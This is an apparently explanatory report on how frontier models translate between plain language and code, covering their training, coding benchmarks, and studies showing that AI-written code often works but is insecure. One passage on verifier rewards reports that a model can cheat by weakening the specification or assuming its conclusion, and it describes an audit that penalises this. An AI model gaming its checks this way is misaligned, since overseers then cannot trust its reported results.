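# Frontier AI models that translate between natural language and code, and what this means for security

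## Natural language, code and what it means to translate between them

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can write a computer program from a description in plain English. It can also explain an existing program in words, rewrite it in another programming language, and recover readable code from the machine code that a processor runs. Most users apply these abilities to ordinary software work. The abilities matter for security because attackers break into programs, often using other programs, and for most of the history of computing only trained people could read or write programs.

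Early code generators followed hand-written rules and worked only in narrow domains, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Later models quickly went from solving under 10% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, to solving more than 95%. A computer can mark the answers because each exercise comes with tests that someone wrote to define what is correct. Most requests for software come without such a definition, which makes the resulting code harder to check.

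### Source code, machine code and ordinary language

Source code is a program as people write it, in a programming language such as Python, C or Rust. It is text, with English-like keywords, names the programmer chose, and comments for other programmers. A processor runs only machine code, a string of numbers that encode very small operations, such as fetching a value from memory, adding two numbers, or jumping to another point in the program if the result is zero. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code. Grace Hopper's team at Remington Rand coined the word "compiler" in 1952, so automatic translation of code is about as old as commercial computing.

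A compiler can translate a program because the designers of the programming language fix its grammar and meaning in advance. These definitions have gaps. The C standard, for instance, leaves the result of some faulty operations undefined, which has caused many security problems. But once a program is running, the processor does one definite thing at each step, regardless of what the programmer intended.

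In ordinary language, by contrast, speakers leave out much of what they mean, and listeners fill it in. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025), a study of requests for chart-drawing programs, starts from the linguists' view that "meaning is never fully encoded in words alone" and distinguishes several ways a request can be unclear. It may be underspecified, with details missing. It may presuppose something false, as when someone asks for sales by region and the data has no regions. Or it may be vague, as in a request for "recent sales", which has no exact cutoff date.

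The request "sort the customers by name" can produce different orders for four customers entered as Zhou, adams, Émond and Baker. Computers store letters as numbers, and capitals have lower numbers than small letters, with accented letters higher still. A program that compares those numbers will typically produce Baker, Zhou, adams, Émond, while one that follows dictionary order will produce adams, Baker, Émond, Zhou. Both results satisfy the request, which also leaves open whether "name" means surname or first name, and whether two customers named Maria Silva should stay in their original order or be listed with the older account first.

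A colleague would ask about these points or guess the answers from knowing the business. A finished program cannot leave them open, so the person or model that writes it settles them all, sometimes inadvertently.

### The directions of translation

Four kinds of translation recur throughout the subject.

| From | To | Usual name | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Source code | Code generation | The translator must decide what the words leave open |
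| Source code | Words | Explanation or summarisation | The translator must leave out most of the detail |
| Source code | Source code in another language | Code translation or porting | The two languages offer different features and guarantees |
| Machine code | Source code | Decompilation | The compiler threw away comments and most names, so the translator must guess them |

Long before AI, programmers had conventional tools for porting and decompilation, which apply fixed rules and often produce output that is hard to read. For open-ended requests in everyday English, and for explanations of unfamiliar code, people usually relied on another programmer. Now one model can cover all four directions because it is trained on both text and code. It can also work as an agent, running commands and reading the results until a task is done. The similarities between code and natural language help.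 Code is highly formal, but according to the 2025 survey, both build larger meanings from small parts, and the meaning of each part depends on its context.

### What makes a translation correct

Where both ends of the translation are programs, there is an exact standard. Call the original program *f* and the translation *g*. The two are behaviourally equivalent if

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every valid input *x*.

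Here *x* stands for everything the program receives, such as files, keystrokes or messages from a network, and *f*(*x*) for everything it produces in response. A translation can be correct even if the code is slow and hard to read.

Checking that a translation meets the standard is much harder than defining the standard. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years, so testers try only a sample. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains that tests check a program on finitely many inputs, whereas a mathematical proof covers all of them. Proofs take far more work, and computability theory shows that no general procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. When researchers report that a model translated some share of programs correctly, they usually mean that the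 translations passed a set of tests.

The word "valid" in the definition excludes the inputs that attackers care about most. Suppose a program written in C sets aside room for a name of forty characters and receives one of four hundred. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra characters can overwrite neighbouring memory, a fault that the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *cyber glossary* lists as a buffer overflow. A translation into Rust would normally stop with an error instead, because Rust by default prevents programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch, a property called memory safety. The two programs handle every valid name the same way but differ on the oversized one, which may be the whole reason for translating.

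A request in words provides no *f*, so there is nothing to compare the new program with until someone supplies a specification, a statement of what the program should do, in precise words, tests or formal logic. For the customer list, one test might be the four names above together with their expected order. A logical rule would cover every output by requiring that no name come alphabetically before the one listed above it. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this rule, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same customers as the input.

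Experts miss such holes too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but an automated check then showed that an empty list would always satisfy it.

Lahiri calls the underlying problem the "intent gap", meaning that a program can run exactly as written and still not do what its user had in mind. In one example, a user asks for duplicates to be removed from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. A typical model writes code that keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted every repeated number gone expected 1, 3, 4, and would get a program that runs without error but gives the wrong answer. Only the user can say which reading is right, so the practical remedy is to ask good questions. A research system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they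 disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the rate at which they judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark exercises, but it makes sense that the method would help, since each answer provides a test of what the user wants.

Explanations are even harder to judge, because an explanation can be accurate and still omit the detail its reader needs. "This program sorts the customers by name" is true of both programs above, including the one that puts Zhou ahead of adams. No equation defines a good explanation, and the standard has to depend on the reader's purpose. Someone checking a program for security wants to know whether it ever does anything it shouldn't, and knowing what the program is for rarely settles that.

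### Vulnerabilities, exploits, malware and patches

What counts as a security vulnerability can also depend on unstated requirements. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something it should not allow, but often nobody has written down what the software should not allow. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, includes such cases in its definition. Its *Vulnerability* says that a vulnerability "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

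A request can leave important requirements implicit. A shop owner might ask for a web page where customers can see their orders. The owner does not add that customers must not see each other's orders, because any human listener would take that for granted. A program that shows any order to anybody would fulfil the literal request but have a serious vulnerability. It would also pass tests based only on the wording of the request.

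Official definitions of *vulnerability* vary in breadth. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen. Some cover only software errors, while others include weak procedures. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Common cyber attacks* (2016), sorts vulnerabilities into flaws, features and user error. Macros in Microsoft Office, which are small programs inside documents, are a feature that attackers have misused since the 1990s. Better code would remove many flaws, but it would do little about a guessable password, which is user error.

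An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Malware is software written to harm or spy on the people whose machines it runs on; one NIST definition is software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. An intruder may use an exploit to get in and malware to do damage afterwards, but many attacks need only one of the two. For example, an intruder who has stolen a password can log in without an exploit.

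A patch is a change that a software maker releases to repair a defect, and it protects only the machines on which it is installed. A vulnerability that the maker doesn't yet know about is called a "zero-day", and there is usually no patch for it. Attackers with specialist knowledge build tools to exploit zero-days and keep them secret. Once others discover these tools in use, the tools usually become widely available, sometimes within a few days according to the National Cyber Security Centre, and far less skilled attackers can then use them against any unpatched machine.

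### What an attacker needs besides code

Exploits and malware are programs that somebody has to write, which made programming a barrier to attacks. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that such work has historically limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Large-scale damage also required expertise. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The security writer Bruce Schneier recalls the episode in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) and thinks the claim was part truth and part bravado.

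It also required more than programming. An attacker faces at least four other barriers:

- Access. The attacker needs a way in, which may be an exploit but may equally be a deceptive email, a stolen password or a dishonest employee.
- Infrastructure. An attack needs servers, accounts and internet addresses to run from, preferably ones that do not lead investigators back to their owner. The MITRE ATT&CK framework, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, treats "resource development" as a goal in its own right, as IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* explains.
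- Judgement inside a network. Once in, the intruder has to work out which machines matter, how to reach them, and what to do when something fails.
- Avoiding detection. Defenders watch their networks, and a careless intruder may lose access before achieving anything.

People who attack for money must also get paid. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a key obstacle to growth for many criminal businesses. Human language can also be an obstacle. In 2022 the UK's National Crime Agency judged it highly likely that a poor command of Russian, the language of the most sophisticated hacking forums, held British offenders back.

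The programming barrier had been falling for decades before AI models could write code, a history that Hughes and colleagues trace. In the 1980s a small number of fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. In the 1990s novices began to use tools that others had written, with little idea of how they worked, and more experienced hackers mocked them as "script kiddies" or "skids". Sellers later found that renting out a working service paid better than selling a tool that customers struggled to operate. This model is known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Most cybercrime today relies on ready-made components of some kind.

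In a 2017 report quoted by Out-Law News, Britain's National Crime Agency described the skill barrier to cybercrime as "lower than it has ever been" and pointed to off-the-shelf hacking tools that cost little or nothing. In *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), published five months before ChatGPT, the agency's analysts called it "almost certain", which on the agency's scale means a probability of at least 95%, that services for hire and video tutorials had lowered the barrier. The typical service floods a website or an opponent's game connection with traffic until it stops working, and the customer writes no code.

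Most of these customers did not get much further with cheap tools. The National Crime Agency described breaking into a network as a marked step up from using such services, because it required real interest in computing and a desire to learn. Of 67 young people it studied in connection with traffic-flooding incidents, eight went on to more serious offences. Skill does not fully explain this, since many users only wanted to win a game, and most low-level offenders stopped after the police contacted them or after they left the circles that had drawn them in. Still, this history means that a fair test of what AI adds, which controlled studies now attempt, should compare an attacker who has AI with one who already has a search engine, video tutorials and a market in ready-made tools.

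## How one model learns to read and write both

A frontier model learns English and Python in the same way. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents and programs, without supplying a grammar of either language or a dictionary between them. They then train it on requests paired with good answers, and after that on tasks where a computer can check the result.

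### Predicting the next token

The first step turns everything into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but it can also be a bracket, a symbol such as ">" or a run of spaces. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary that covers both ordinary language and code. The first line of the short Python function below is a comment, which the computer ignores.

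```
# Return the larger of two numbers
def larger(a, b):
    return a if a > b else b
```

The model processes this as a single sequence of roughly thirty tokens. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "return a if a", either ">" or "<" would give a program that runs. Only the comment and the function's name indicate which is correct.

Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, for a sequence is

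*L* = −Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Here *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. *P* is the probability the model gave *y*ₜ after reading those earlier tokens, the vertical bar means "given", and Σ adds up the results for every position in the sequence. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the loss a positive number. With natural logarithms, giving ">" a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while giving it 0.01 adds about 4.6.

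An algorithm then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text. To predict ">" correctly across many such functions, the model has to learn that "larger" corresponds to that symbol. If the comment had said "smaller", the right token would have been "<". When the description comes after the code, the same loss trains the model to predict the description from the code, which is why one model can both write code and explain it.

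Programmers unintentionally produce huge numbers of such pairs. They write comments and manuals for their code. They also attach a short description to each change they save to a shared project, so the project's history may hold the old lines, the new lines and a sentence such as "Sort customers by surname instead of first name". On question-and-answer sites, people ask in words and get replies in code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* names one of these sites, Stack Overflow, as a source of training material, along with GitHub, where programmers store and share projects. For other kinds of translation, researchers can generate the pairs. Anyone with a compiler, for example, can make training pairs for a decompiler by turning source code into machine code.

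Many of the pairs are bad. Comments go out of date when somebody changes the code beneath them, and many programmers describe a change with little more than "fix bug". More fundamentally, the loss measures how well the model predicts what programmers wrote, good or bad, so a model that predicts perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, including security flaws.

### From prediction to following requests

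A model with only this first training works poorly as an assistant. Given "Write a function that returns the larger of two numbers", it may continue with a second exercise, because sentences like that often appear in lists of exercises. Instruction training corrects this. Developers collect requests with good responses and train the model further on them, typically counting the loss only on the response tokens. The formula is the same as before, but the earlier tokens now include the request.

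This still teaches the model by imitation, and how closely code matches an example is a crude measure of whether it works. If the model writes the function above with "<" in place of ">", it gets only one token wrong out of about thirty, but the program gives the wrong answer for every pair of unequal numbers.

### Learning from test results

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For code, the measure of success is usually whether the program passes tests. One common method is group relative policy optimisation. The model gets a programming task and writes several programs, say eight. A computer runs each of them against the tests in an isolated environment and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The method then scores program *i* relative to the group:

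*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where *r*ᵢ is the program's own reward. If two of the eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first group and lowers it for the second. Nobody has to write a model answer, and the model can arrive at solutions that no programmer showed it.

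If all eight programs fail, none of them is better than average and the model learns nothing from the task. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* that code the computer cannot parse earns the same zero as code that runs and fails every test. They trained four small models with each of five rewards separately. For Qwen2.5-Coder, rewarding test results worked best on HumanEval, the set of short exercises on which early code models scored poorly. Its score rose from 88.4% to 91.5%, or five more of the 164 exercises, but its score on a harder set fell slightly. For DiffuCoder, which refines a whole draft instead of writing from left to right, the same reward lowered the HumanEval score from 65.2% to 59.1%. The paper recommends a reward that takes less computation, an automatic check for faults that doesn't run the program.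 Most of the differences amount to a handful of exercises, so they give little basis for ranking the rewards. The results show more clearly that rewarding passed tests does not reliably improve a small model.

Larger models have gained more consistently. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that it started from Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already had extensive reinforcement learning on code. More of this training added five or six points on many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. That fits the idea that checkable rewards drive progress, although laboratories also deliberately targeted those two fields.

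A reward based on tests measures only what the tests check. A program that stores the expected answers would get the full reward, and so might the shop page that shows any customer's orders to anybody.

A program verifier, which checks a proof that the code meets its formal specification, closes part of this gap. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to supply the reward. In one example, the model must write a function that finds a number in a list. If the function returns a position in the list, the specification requires that the number appear there and nowhere earlier. The model writes both the code and the proof, and earns partial credit for each part of the proof that holds.

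A model can cheat a verifier too, by weakening the specification or by assuming what it was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues therefore added an audit that overrides the verifier. A complete proof scores between 2 and 3, and a partial proof that doesn't cheat scores between 0 and 1. Altering the specification scores zero or less, and assuming the conclusion scores −2 or less, which is worse than submitting nothing. On programs held back from training, the share that the verifier accepted rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% under a simple pass-or-fail reward. Someone still has to write the specification, though, and in the benchmark that Ma and colleagues drew from real software projects, the median specification was 117 lines long.

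### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, developers connect it to an ordinary program that runs the commands it writes and adds the results to its sequence of tokens. The model then predicts the next tokens as before, but the sequence now includes results such as an error message or a failed test.

In the customer list example, a test expects the order adams, Baker, Émond, Zhou. The agent's first program compares the numbers that encode the letters and returns Baker, Zhou, adams, Émond. The test fails, and the agent compares the two lists. It then changes the program to convert every name to lowercase before comparing. This gives adams, Baker, Zhou, Émond, with Émond still misplaced because "é" has a higher number than "z". On the third try, the agent uses a comparison that follows dictionary order, and the test passes.

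The loop makes single mistakes matter much less, since the model can recover from a failed first draft. It also makes training more like real work. Ma and colleagues gave their model up to 20 turns per task to run the code, use the verifier to find what remained unproved, and revise. When the model also had to repair a real software project, the share of problems it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5% after training, as judged by tests it had not seen.

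### Codex and the value of repeated attempts

Much of this approach goes back to Codex, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues took models from the GPT-3 family, which had learned mainly from ordinary text, and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub projects. Python marks structure with indentation, so they added tokens for runs of spaces, which cut the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%.

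The researchers also wrote HumanEval, a set of programming exercises graded by running tests, because comparing a program's text with a reference answer is a poor way to tell whether it works. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the exercises on its first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. When the researchers chained simple steps together in one description, each extra step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two or three. They also trained a version to describe code in words, and graded its output by hand because tests couldn't check it.

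To measure what repeated attempts are worth, the paper used pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For each exercise, researchers generate *n* programs, count the number *c* that pass, and compute

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* that are all wrong. The second divided by the first is the chance that a random selection contains no correct program, and pass@*k* is 1 minus that chance. With 10 attempts of which 3 are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five of the 10, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all exercises.

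Because pass@1 is an average over exercises, it doesn't show how much a model would gain from more attempts. With five independent attempts per exercise, a model that has a 30% chance on every exercise would solve about 83% of them on average, while a model with the same pass@1 that always solves 30% of the exercises and never solves the rest would stay at 30%.

Somebody also has to recognise the correct program. A user with five programs, no tests and no time to read them is little better off than with one. Chen and colleagues measured the difference using a version of Codex that they had trained further on self-contained functions. Given 100 attempts at each exercise, the model produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the exercises. When they instead chose one program per exercise without running the tests, by picking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability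 per token, their choice was correct for 44.5%.

When a model's output can be checked reliably, the model can make up for limited skill by making many attempts. According to the 2025 survey, DeepMind's AlphaCode reached roughly the level of a median human competitor in simulated programming contests by generating many programs and filtering them. Proofs can be checked even more strictly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's model writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

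Some security work is also easy to check. Checking whether an exploit works against a practice machine is about as easy as checking whether a list is in order, so a model that is unlikely to succeed on any one attempt may still succeed after many tries. On somebody else's network, however, each failed attempt risks alerting the defenders.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, but they expected that stronger models might, and called for continued study. They thought that limiting use and monitoring for abuse would help in the near term but might become less effective as models improved. They also warned that Codex could suggest insecure code to users who trusted it too much. Codex failed most short exercises on its first try, so we can infer very little about the models of 2026 from their judgment about malware.

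### Coding ability in late 2026

HumanEval can no longer separate the best models, and newer benchmarks require more than a short function that passes its tests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark that tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each task gives an agent a real project and one problem to fix. Graders then apply hidden tests and criteria written by a maintainer, covering correctness, style and the project's conventions.

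Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, made the tasks larger and the requests less complete. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should find and fix both. This matters for security because an attacker can exploit the bug that remains if only one is fixed. A change scores zero if it fails any essential criterion and otherwise gets a weighted score, so a result of 45% does not mean that maintainers would accept 45% of the changes.

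| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, came within about three points of GPT-6 Astra on the older version but fell nineteen points behind on the new one. Models that look nearly equal on well-described tasks can evidently differ a lot when they have to work out what the request leaves out.

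In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest score in the company's launch comparison. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the comparison was not quite even, because Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 41.1%, ran at a medium one. Effort settings control how much work a model does before it finishes. At the maximum setting, Fable's average cost rose to $44.70 per task, but it scored lower than at the second-highest setting.

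METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures something different: how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. It times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same ones. In its original method, from 2025, it fits a curve that can be written as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's "time horizon". When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would succeed at 75% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour ones. The horizon refers to human working time, and the model itself may finish far sooner.

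These estimates became very uncertain as the tasks became too easy for the models. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often estimated how long they took humans instead of measuring it. It added far longer tasks for its November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that on the original plot, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. The update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

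METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement, where they did much worse. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has a test that a computer can run thousands of times during training.

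## From a description to a program, and the flaws that come with it

A model fills the gaps in a request by predicting what is likely, as it does for everything else it produces. Someone who asks for a page listing a shop's customers will probably get a heading, aligned columns and a sensible message for an empty list, because most such pages have them. These guesses save the user a lot of typing and are often better than what the user would have thought to specify. But a choice is likely only because many programmers made it or because it passed the tests during training, and plenty of insecure code is both common and able to pass tests.

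### Why users leave security out

Users notice at once when a page lacks a search box they asked for, but a missing protection makes no difference until somebody misuses the program, which people trying out a new page seldom do. Many security requirements also concern what must never happen, so stating them requires some knowledge of how attacks work.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that even professional developers rarely mention security when they ask an AI assistant for code. Each of the 44 participants wrote one program with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. One program had to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other had to count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's consent. The researchers told all participants that they would grade the programs for security,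 but only two participants mentioned it in their requests to Copilot. Programs written with Copilot worked more often but were not significantly more secure, and many participants did not notice the remaining flaws.

For example, a well-known mistake with encrypted connections is to accept any server's certificate without checking it. A program with this flaw will pass an ordinary test because it connects to the right server, but it will also connect to an impostor.

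*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study based on interviews with and observation of 15 software engineers, also concluded that assistants do not apply security constraints by default and that users have to ask for them.

### A page for looking up orders

The shop's order page shows the problem in code. Suppose the owner asks a model to "make a page where customers can type in an order number and see their order". A literal version needs only two steps:

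```
def show_order(number):
    order = find_order(number)
    return make_page(order)
```

The owner types in a recent order number, sees the right order and is satisfied. Then a customer named Baker mistypes a digit and enters the number of Zhou's order. The page shows Baker what Zhou bought and where Zhou lives.

| Part of the job | In the request? | What a careful version does |
|---|---|---|
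| Find the order and show it | Yes | The same |
| Establish who is asking | No | Requires the customer to log in |
| Decide whether this customer may see this order | Only in the word "their" | Compares the order's owner with the person who logged in |
| Choose which details to show | No | Leaves out payment details and staff notes |
| Deal with an unknown number | No | Gives the same reply as for somebody else's order |
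| Handle whatever the customer types | No | Treats it purely as a number to look up, never as part of a command |

The central addition is a single condition:

```
def show_order(number, customer):
    order = find_order(number)
    if order is None or order.customer != customer:
        return "Order not found"
    return make_page(order)
```

Here `customer` is the person who has logged in. Baker gets the same reply for Zhou's order as for a number that doesn't exist, so nobody can use the page to learn which order numbers are real.

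Each line of the short version is correct on its own. The same code would be fine for looking up bus departures, because timetables are public. A model has to infer from the word "order", and perhaps from "their", that the information is private.

### How often agents add what nobody asked for

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents protect a program without being told to. The benchmark, LSCBench, appeared in October and is based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from public records of known flaws, and security experts adapted the other 35 from their own companies' Java applications. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the flawed code from its project and asked an agent to write the missing code from a specification that explained what it must do but never mentioned security. They did this at three scales, removing individual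 functions, whole files, or a large part of the project, which makes 450 tasks in seven programming languages.

Hidden tests then grade the result. The functional tests check that the program meets the specification, and the security tests check whether an attack on the running program succeeds. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the original flawed code passed the functional tests and failed the security ones, and that the repaired code passed both. They also ran the flawed code with the repair pasted in as comments, and kept only the tests that this version still failed.

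The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. If a user had accepted every program that worked, most of the accepted programs would have been vulnerable.

In one task, the agent Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug that they exposed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a library's default settings, which are too permissive about what the files contain. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed both sets of tests.

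The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of protection that a task required:

| What the code must do | Working and secure, average of six agents |
|---|---|
| Stay within its own memory | 34.3% |
| Keep to the permitted files and folders | 24.3% |
| Prevent outside input from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Rebuild stored data without trusting it blindly | 19.0% |
| Check who may do what | 18.3% |
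| Reject unsuitable input | 14.6% |
| Refuse to contact forbidden addresses | 2.4% |
| Withhold private information | 0.7% |

The last figure is one success in 144 attempts. Programmers write a memory check next to the code that needs it, and good ones include it by habit. The protections in the lower half mostly depend on a policy that appears nowhere in the code or the specification, such as which customers may see which orders. Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests may be part of the cause. That would fit how such rewards work, but they did not test this explanation.

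Taking more turns did not help much either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns per task, while three of the other agents took about twice as many and produced secure code for fewer tasks. Agents completed fewer of the larger tasks, but the share that was both working and secure unexpectedly held steady or rose, reaching nearly a third for GPT-5.6 Sol when it rebuilt a large part of a project. Wu and colleagues think that an agent filling a small gap in existing code may be led to reproduce the original flawed solution, whereas an agent that designs the whole module chooses its own checks.

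They also reran four of the agents with an extra sentence asking for a secure program without plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained 16 to 17 points, with little change in how much of their code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained about one point. Even with the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than half the tasks. The reminder barely helped with private information or forbidden addresses, and an owner who asks for a "secure" order page still hasn't specified who may see what information.

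Every task behind the 25.1% figure sits at a spot where earlier code had a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured difficult cases, so the figure is not the share of ordinary AI-written programs that are secure. The original programmers' code would score zero. Some agents also appeared to reproduce a project's published code from memory, including the flaw, and Claude Fable 5 lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety filters rejected them.

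### Why other tests give other figures

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, report a very similar top score, 23.8%, for quite different reasons. They traced 105 memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects back to the change in which a programmer had introduced each one, then gave agents the same assignment. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, running in a program called SWE-agent. Its code worked in only 46.7% of the tasks. The combined score is a product:

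share working and secure = share working × share of the working code that is secure.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's code worked 46.7% of the time, and 51% of the working code was secure. For Claude Fable 5 on LSCBench, the figures were roughly 90% and 28%. The older model failed mainly because its code didn't work, and the newer one mainly because its working code was insecure. This doesn't mean that models have become less careful, since Chen and colleagues tested only memory safety, which the agents in LSCBench handled best. They also refused credit for code that triggered a new warning from an automatic scanner, although about half of the 120 flagged programs they checked by hand were not vulnerable.

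Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives a much higher average pass rate of 56%. Veracode sells code-security testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI-written code needs testing. Its pass rate measures only security, which by itself makes it higher than a combined score. The average also depends on the mix of the 80 tasks. Models passed 87% of the tasks on choosing cryptographic algorithms and 83% of those on keeping visitors' text out of database commands, but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets text from one visitor run as code in another's browser.

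Veracode stresses that the average has hardly changed since its first report, when it was 55%. The best new model it tested, GPT-5.5, reached 68%, while six of the eleven new models scored between 50% and 53%. The averages it gives for coding models (51%) and general-purpose models (52%) are both below the overall 56%, so they probably cover a different set of models. Small changes in any of these numbers therefore deserve little weight.

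Unlike Veracode, Kadam found in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) that security rose with capability across thirteen current models. Kadam also ran frontier agents on SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) that covers 79 types of weakness. The agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. The corresponding figure for Claude Fable 5 on LSCBench is closer to two in three. Kadam warns against comparing studies that detect flaws in different ways, and that warning seems right here. Working code is often insecure across the benchmarks, but they all select tasks in which a flaw is easy to make.

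### Flaws that spread through existing code

Most professional programming adds to an existing project, and an agent reads parts of that project before it writes. Since it predicts new code from what it has read, insecure code in those parts could make it more likely to write insecure code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November by keeping the task the same and changing only the code around it.

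In 96 of the tasks, an agent had to write a web application's backend, the part that runs on a company's servers, in a folder next to finished applications that the new program did not need. Compared with having no other applications there, insecure ones lowered the share of programs that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Applications with flaws that could not occur in the new program made little consistent difference, which suggests that the agents were copying particular patterns rather than writing less secure code in general.

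The effect was far larger in real C and C++ projects, where agents had to use the surrounding code. Sun and colleagues prepared two versions of each of 20 tasks. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check in one version and lacked it in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of its attempts when the similar code had the check and 42% when it didn't. All five agents tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse without the check, by at least 25 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. The study used only 20 tasks from five projects, chosen because they contained a similar piece of code, so the size of the gap may differ in other software.

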